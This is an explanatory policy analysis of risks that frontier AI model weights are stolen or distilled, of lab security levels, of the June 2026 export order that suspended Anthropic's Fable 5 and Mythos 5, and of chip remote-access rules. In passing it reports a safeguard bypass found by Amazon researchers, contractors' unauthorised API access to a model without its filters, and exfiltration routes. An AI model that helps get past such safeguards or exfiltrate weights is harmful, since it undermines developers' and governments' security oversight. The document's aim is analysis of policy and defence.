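Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. American companies rarely disclose their models' sizes, so this example assumes a round figure of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file would be 1,000 gigabytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to load the model with 128 gigabytes to spare.

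The spare memory limits how many people can use the model at once, because the server has to keep a record of its calculations for each conversation, and the record grows as the conversation does. If other software takes 28 gigabytes and each long conversation takes 4, the server can handle 25 of these conversations at a time. Storing each weight in half a byte would free another 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

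Twenty-five simultaneous conversations would be plenty for a hacking unit or a small design bureau. A public service handling 100,000 at once would need 4,000 of these servers, or 32,000 chips, twice the number Huawei could offer DeepSeek. Stolen weights would therefore suit a small secret user much better than a company with millions of customers. Export controls are also less likely to stop the small user, since eight chips are much easier to smuggle than 32,000.

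The text that Chinese developers allegedly collected from Claude may be about as large as this weight file. Lambert estimates about 160 to 410 billion tokens, or 0.64 to 1.64 terabytes at roughly four bytes a token. But a file's size is a poor guide to what its owner can do with it. A list of a million solved additions might take up 20 megabytes, while a program that adds any two numbers needs a tiny fraction of that. The list helps only with the sums on it, unless its owner can work out the general rule.

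A collection of answers likewise covers only what the developer asked about, and many of the answers repeat one another. The developer also has to train a student model on them, whereas stolen weights are ready to use, even on questions the thief has not yet thought of.

A small amount of text can still transfer a lot of capability. DeepSeek trained its Qwen and Llama students on only about 17 gigabytes of examples, a fortieth of the size of R1's weights at one byte each, yet the 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's lead in contest mathematics. Someone who wants one narrow skill may get most of it by distillation, and would then have little reason to steal the weights.

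### Leaks, stolen documents and an unauthorised key

The best-known leaks of model weights happened through people the developer had allowed to have them, and did not involve a state or a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. None of the leaked models was the strongest of its day.

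The best-documented theft of AI secrets for use in China involved no weights, as far as the public record shows. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Someone who stole only the weights would not have this knowledge, although a chip design is of limited use without a factory that can make the chip.

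In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the seven trade-secret counts but threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had evidence that Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The case proves that a Google employee took valuable secrets, but not that the Chinese state received them.

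Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (NDTV Profit) reports that he thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). By mid-October, Washington had still not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. Training on a model's answers is less plainly illegal than copying confidential documents.

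In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, without taking its weights. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they were a small group from a private online forum and gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

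Anthropic's account, published in August, appears to describe the same incident. Anthropic said a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It found that nobody had taken weights or customer data. If the contractors had copied the weights, the tip would have come too late to stop them using the model.

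The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy service would keep a successful theft secret, and the victim might not notice it or might choose not to make it public. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework that would count the unauthorised removal of a large model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If the law also required companies to report such incidents promptly, a lack of reports would be stronger evidence that no theft had happened.

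### How well the companies could stop a state

Most discussions of this risk use a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The scale rates a company's defences by the strongest kind of attacker they would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker that the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
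| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state hacking service |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states |

Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and that it discloses little about its defences to avoid helping attackers, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

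The exact rating is therefore uncertain, but by Anthropic's own account, its security falls short of level 4. The company acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Mehta. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek report, but it did not give itself a level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that other developers have made no public commitments on security.

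A company has to defend every route to the weights because a thief needs only one. The RAND study lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. If each kind had an independent 1% chance of success, a thief who tried them all would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁸). Real attacks are not independent or equally likely to succeed, but the example shows why strong protection against most of them may not be enough.

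The large size of model weights helps defenders. A service that answers 10 million requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, sends out about 40 gigabytes of text. At that rate, sending out one terabyte would take 25 days, so a strict limit on outgoing data could make copying the weights over the network very slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a model's operations and outputs are largely predictable, which makes unusual activity easier to spot. But a thief can hide in the large volume of normal customer traffic, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It would not have stopped Ding either, because his 2,000 pages, at 100 kilobytes each, would take up only 0.2 gigabytes.

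Stronger defences would be expensive, and Rosen says they could also slow the companies' research, because the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, check suppliers more carefully and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. A company that sells hosted access also can't isolate the model completely, because customers' requests have to reach it. Level 5 is even harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn the level into requirements for data centres, describes attackers with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

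Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, called for stricter protection against theft once a model passed certain capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the roadmap for its own work. This has some logic, because a state that cannot break into one laboratory can try another with a similar model. But competitors do not have to follow the recommendations, so the recommendations do not protect anyone's weights. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require the companies to do much more.

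### Copies in foreign data centres

An American company can sell hosted access abroad without sending its weights there. A request from Singapore reaches the United States in a fraction of a second, much less time than a long answer takes to generate. Companies may still prefer to run models abroad because chips and electricity are available there or because customers want their data to stay in the country. Every data centre that serves the model independently needs a complete copy of the weights.

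Each copy of a model's weights gives more people a chance to steal them. A site abroad has its own technicians, guards and suppliers, some of whom may work for a cloud partner rather than the developer. The host government can order a search or seize the machines, and a third country's spies may find it easier to recruit staff there than in the United States. Encryption protects stored weights, but chips need them decrypted to run the model. Some chips can shield data from the rest of the server while the model runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this shielding insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings and recommends developing stronger hardware protection.

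A single badly protected site can add a lot to the total risk of theft. Suppose a company keeps copies of a model's weights at ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of losing at least one copy is about 10%. Adding an eleventh site with a 5% chance raises the total to about 14%. Closing that one site would reduce the risk slightly more than closing five of the others.

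However, a site's distance from America is a poor measure of its risk of theft. A well-guarded building in Norway may be safer than a poorly guarded one in Nevada, and Ding took his documents while working for Google in California. An AI company could also keep its newest models in the United States and run only older ones abroad. If free Chinese models already match an older model, a thief would gain little from its weights.

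The United States announced an export control on the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025 and later dropped it. China is now considering a similar control on its own models. A draft from its commerce ministry could restrict the overseas deployment of language models that the ministry considers "world-leading", according to Luz Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba has also released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

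### Weighing a rare theft against routine copying

Theft would give a Chinese buyer more than an account or a set of training answers, but it may also be much less likely. One way to compare the routes is to multiply three numbers:

expected transfer = probability × completeness × shelf life

Probability is the chance that the buyer succeeds within a year. Completeness is the share of the model's advantage over the best alternative that the buyer can actually use. Shelf life is how many months pass before the buyer can get the same ability from a free model or loses what it gained. The result is in months of full advantage. The figures below are invented only to illustrate the calculation.

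| Route | Probability | Completeness | Shelf life (months) | Expected transfer (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access through a reseller | 90% | 60% | 2 | 1.1 |
| Distillation | 90% | 30% | 6 | 1.6 |
| Theft, if it is unlikely | 2% | 100% | 6 | 0.1 |
| Theft, if it is likely | 40% | 100% | 6 | 2.4 |

With these figures, theft is a bigger concern than distillation only if it is more than 27% likely. A thief without enough chips would get less than 100% of the advantage, which would raise the threshold.

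The earlier model weights are stolen, the longer the thief's advantage lasts. If Chinese models trail by six months, a thief who takes the weights two months before the model's release has eight months before a free equivalent appears, while one who takes them four months after release has two. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but the measured lags of roughly four to eight months suggest a smaller loss for a model already on sale. The loss could still run to years if the thief used the model to speed up its own AI research, or if the lag would be much longer without distillation.

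The formula also leaves out the damage a buyer can do. One month with a model without safeguards might be enough to complete a weapon design or break into a power grid. An official who cares mainly about such disasters could reasonably worry more about a 2% chance of theft than about constant distillation by companies that sell chatbots.

No published probability of theft is reliable enough to settle the comparison. Suppose five companies have each held frontier weights for three years, and nobody has stolen any. If each company had a 1% chance of theft every year, a clean record would occur 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). At 10%, it would still occur 21% of the time. The record therefore can't rule out either rate, yet the chance that at least one of the five loses its weights in a given year is 5% at the lower rate, well below the 27% threshold, and 41% at the higher rate, well above it. If some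 thefts go undetected, the record is even less informative.

Expert judgement can't fill this gap yet. RAND's study estimated how feasible each kind of attack would be for each class of attacker, but the probability of a theft also depends on how often states try. Intelligence agencies may know something about how often that happens, and the companies know more about their own defences, but both have good reasons to keep quiet. There is some public evidence of what Chinese hackers can do. *The New York Times* reported in December 2026 that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of using AI tools to breach several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. That makes a successful theft of weights more plausible, although a laboratory may guard its weights differently from how the FBI guards its networks.

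The probability of theft may also depend on the rules for hosted access. A state that can't buy access to a frontier model, either directly or through resellers, has more reason to steal one. This is a weak argument for selling to Chinese state-linked buyers, because a military unit that can't send its secrets to an American server has a strong reason to steal the weights whether or not it can open an account.

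## The June 2026 order restricting access to Fable and Mythos

Until June 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves which foreigners could use the models on their servers. That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that giving a foreigner access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 was an export that needed a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later without settling whether export law covers hosted access.

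### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused a wide range of requests about hacking. Mythos 5 refused less, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out.

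At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without setting a general rule. The licence requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. National Law Review calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

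The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). That evening, Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company shut off both models within hours but kept older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 running.

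On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. For the next few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but the public still couldn't use Fable 5.

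Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

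Anthropic describes these promises as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear how many of them Commerce demanded. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentions only BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks that the models "now" presented. He did not concede that the first letter had exceeded his powers.

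### Why BIS had not treated remote use as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. Sending any of these abroad is an export. Revealing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lawyers therefore ask what, if anything, a provider transfers when someone uses its computers remotely.

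The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) first addressed cloud computing in January 2009, when it told a company that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. It also said that the provider was not the exporter of results that a user abroad downloaded, and did not have to ask about the user's nationality.

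The opinion left some limits in place. Sending a user controlled software or unpublished technical instructions still counts as an export. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone develop chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so. BIS therefore already had some power over a hosted service that knowingly helped a weapons programme, but a provider that sees only a reseller's account may not know that it is helping one.

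In 2011 BIS decided that customers' stored data does not become a deemed export to foreign technicians when they maintain a cloud provider's servers, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

The third opinion, from November 2014, covers the situation most like offering an AI model through an API. It concerned customers who use a program's full features on an American server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that no software was exported, even when the user was a foreign government. But it added that there "may be export of technology in this context". This may help Commerce, because a model's answer can contain technical information the customer did not have before.

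### The letter's legal basis

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when an export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

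The first provision fits the stated fear but not the scope of the order. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the letter required a licence for every foreign person, including, for example, a nurse in Norway. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis carried by Mondaq, thinks the risk has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knows of no precedent for using this provision to control access so broadly. Commerce might reply that an order limited to China would be easy to evade through Singapore or a reseller.

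The second provision requires an interagency review and public notice before Commerce names an emerging technology (section 4817). Four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had taken those steps before naming the models. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one.

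Even if Fable 5 counts as controlled technology, Commerce must show that using the model amounts to receiving that technology. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Using Fable doesn't reveal the model's weights, just as using a bank's services doesn't reveal the bank's software.

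Commerce could respond that distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Showing object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a chat into a release of Fable. The comparison helps less with users abroad, because sending them object code would be an export of software, although Anthropic sends them only answers and not a program.

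Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating the model's answers as the technology. This avoids the question of whether technology is released, because the user receives the answer. It would also fit the qualification in BIS's 2014 opinion. An answer that explains how to make a controlled radar component could need a licence, but one that fixes a shopping website would not. Commerce's letter is harder to justify this way because it restricted the whole model, whatever users asked it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

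Anthropic might also have argued that software available to the general public is exempt from the EAR. If using Fable amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had arguably already released it to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's refusal to serve China and some other countries weakens that argument, and nobody outside the company could download the model.

The Treasury could also use its sanctions powers to restrict access, because its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the law behind those powers protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Sanctions would also require the government to identify a foreign threat, which is difficult when the restriction applies to Canadians as well as Chinese officers.

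### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 law and that the order restricted informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

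Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left little for the judge to block. No court appears to have published a ruling on the order since. A court may never decide whether hosted access is an export unless Commerce sends another such letter and the recipient or a customer sues.

Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate, alongside exports and transfers, and would let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Michael Lawler, the bill's Republican sponsor, seemed to assume that BIS lacked this power. He said in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that, as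 the law stood, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

His statement is awkward for Commerce, which claimed the power five months later. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS needed new authority. That is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. BIS's three opinions are probably stronger evidence against the order, since they remain on its website and companies have relied on them for years.

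The bill's supporters mostly talk about rented chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which endorses the bill and its Senate version, gives advanced AI chips as its example of what foreign adversaries access through the cloud. The bill could still matter for models, because it would give BIS clear authority over remote access to anything subject to the EAR. BIS would then have to say which models it wanted to control and why. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of its control list, so developers would know in advance which models raised concern.

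After the House vote the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. By then BIS had issued a separate rule on rented computing power. Late that month, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described the bill as having passed only the House. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

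### What the order assumed about capability

Lutnick's letter was about what a foreign intelligence service could do with Fable or Mythos while it had access to them. An order aimed at preventing copying of the models would probably have limited how many answers one customer could collect, because distillation needs so many. A hacking unit might need only a few dozen exchanges to find a useful flaw, so a limit on volume would hardly affect it.

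The order therefore makes sense only if Fable 5 could give such a unit something it couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic says the Amazon report showed no such capability. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic is right, the reported bypass would not have helped a Chinese unit with those tasks, because a Chinese model could already do them.

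However, those tasks don't show what a better bypass might have unlocked. Suppose a unit can exploit 20 of 100 known flaws with a free Chinese model and could exploit 50 with Mythos 5. Fable adds nothing if its safeguards block everything beyond the free model's abilities, but it lets the unit exploit 30 more flaws if someone finds a bypass that works on every kind of attack. Amazon's report, as Anthropic describes it, was evidence that Fable added nothing, while the order guarded against the possibility of a broader bypass.

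Officials had some reason to worry about the second. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass for those safeguards. Acting before the facts were clear could be sensible, because a service can be restored after a few weeks, while the theft of a ministry's files can't be undone. The case for acting early was stronger because Anthropic had needed ten days to trace and shut down the espionage campaign it detected in 2025.

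At the July hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said BIS had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and referred questions about the technical analysis to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce has not published that analysis. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the order is harder to justify on technical grounds.

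In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument. The House members did not share that interest, but their question about open-weight models raises much the same problem, because Commerce can't recall those models, including GLM-5.2, which came out that same month.

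The order probably took little authorized access away from Chinese buyers, because Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies had already left most of them dependent on resellers or false accounts. The shutdown cut off that unauthorized access too. A partial ban would have missed any reseller with a convincing American identity. Shutting off access for everyone was therefore more effective against resale than anything Anthropic had tried, but it lasted only 18 days and was far too costly to keep up.

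Allies lost more than China, since many of them had lawful access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners abroad. A foreign bank that has lost access to a model overnight has good reason to keep an open-weight model ready, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

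### Why Anthropic could not screen by nationality

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. BIS had given providers little reason to build one, since it had said in its 2009 opinion that they did not need to ask. Companies instead based their controls on location, payment and, in Anthropic's case, ownership. Those controls could not show whether a user was a foreign national, so they could not identify a French engineer working in Chicago as covered by the order or an American working in Paris as exempt.

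Asking all users for identity documents would have only partly helped Anthropic identify the people the order covered. An American driving licence usually doesn't show whether the holder is a citizen. The order also exempted foreigners with lawful permanent residence, so Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status. Even then, it would not have known who was using a resold account.

The API makes the problem harder. Suppose a New York insurer has built Fable into software that 2,000 employees use, 150 of whom are foreign nationals. Every request reaches Anthropic with the insurer's key, so only the insurer could identify the sender. National Law Review notes that requests may also come from autonomous agents or from internal tools that automatically switch to the newest model. Even when an agent sends the request, a foreign national may read the result, so the insurer would have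 to control who sees results throughout its own systems, and its suppliers might have to do the same.

The exemptions of 26 June avoided this problem. Commerce listed organisations it trusted and allowed their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic already knew its Glasswing partners, so it could check requests against a short list of customers. That explains why Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. Fable 5 had too many users for such a list, and Commerce eventually removed the nationality test for it.

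A spy may work for a trusted organisation, but the organisation can vet its staff, keep its own records and lose its access if it breaks the rules. A buyer's employer or owner is also usually a better clue to Chinese state links than the buyer's passport. A Chinese student in Boston may have no connection with the state, and an American citizen may be selling accounts to a contractor in Chengdu.

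### Staged release

Ten days before the order, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for vetting frontier models. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) says the government would get up to a month to examine a model before public release. Developers could also work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. At the July hearing, a Democratic congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

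At least one other developer had already cooperated. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks. Mayer Brown's account does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which The News International listed in July among the models under American restrictions.

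Anthropic staged its releases both before and after the order. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Giving partners a few weeks' early access only delays the public release, but ordinary customers may never get the Mythos versions.

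Releasing a model to partners first shortens the lead that hosted access can give a Chinese buyer over waiting for a Chinese model. If Chinese models trail American ones by four months and partners get access one month before the public, the lead is at most three months. If the public version never gets a particular ability, hosted access gives ordinary customers no lead in that ability.

Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. They had about four months to find and fix flaws in their own systems before GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at building browser exploits, became available for anyone to download.

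## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shifted its focus from American models to the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad to build their own models. Its interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November. Companies must comply immediately, while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

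Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly to supply computing to Chinese customers, as BIS tightened its controls on China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

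### What a chip tenant takes home

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Malaysia for three months. It uploads its own software and training data, trains a model and downloads the weights. The data centre's operator knows how many chips the developer used and for how long, but usually not what it computed. When the lease ends, the developer still has the model, which it can run in China, alter or publish.

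A customer that loses access to Claude keeps the answers it has already received. The shipbuilder in the earlier example kept about 3% of its gain after losing its account. If the developer loses its rented computing power, it keeps everything its new model can do, as long as it has chips to run it, but it loses the means to train the next one.

However, a developer that rents chips still has to supply the data, methods and engineers, so the shipbuilder, which has no AI laboratory, would gain little from renting them to train a model. A developer that has already collected Claude's answers can use rented chips to train a student model on those answers, and so benefit from both kinds of remote access.

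### The limit of 12 million

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the exporter knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. American export law counts Hong Kong as part of China.

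The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Alibaba's Singapore unit therefore counts as Chinese, although its location was enough for OpenAI and Google to sell it their services.

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. For each chip, this is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The limit is 12 million for all the chips together:

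12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the limit once it provides 758 H100s. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also cross it.

Twelve million TPP is far too little computing power to train a frontier model. At 16 bits, it equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. An earlier American rule would have begun to control a model's weights at 10²⁶ training operations. If the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, a training run of that size would take about ten and a half years.

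The limit can stop a large pre-training run, but distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a student model on an American model's answers, could stay far below it. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training a 32-billion-parameter student on three passes over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of examples would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or between two and three hours on the same chips. Reinforcement learning would take longer.

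Splitting a large job between buildings doesn't avoid the new limit, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", sites that share work as a single system. A small data centre can also need a licence under an older rule, section 744.23, which covers advanced chips exported "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says this includes any data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. A site with 600 H100s, 400 of them rented by a Chinese developer, is below the new limit but is covered by section 744.23.

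### Customer checks and the 90-day deadline

A company selling chips to a data centre has to find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's checks on those customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

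The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil buys 5,000 chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company, the operator needs permission because BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt from this requirement.

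Operators that were already providing this much computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition those licences would lift. Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline could "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main risk to the operator would be difficulty buying more chips.

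BIS made an exception for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content. A Chinese social media company could keep renting chips to choose which videos people see, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS, but could not use them to train a chatbot.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms do not include among the new countries. The firms may be describing the same requirements differently, because Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries.

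### Does it reach hosted models?

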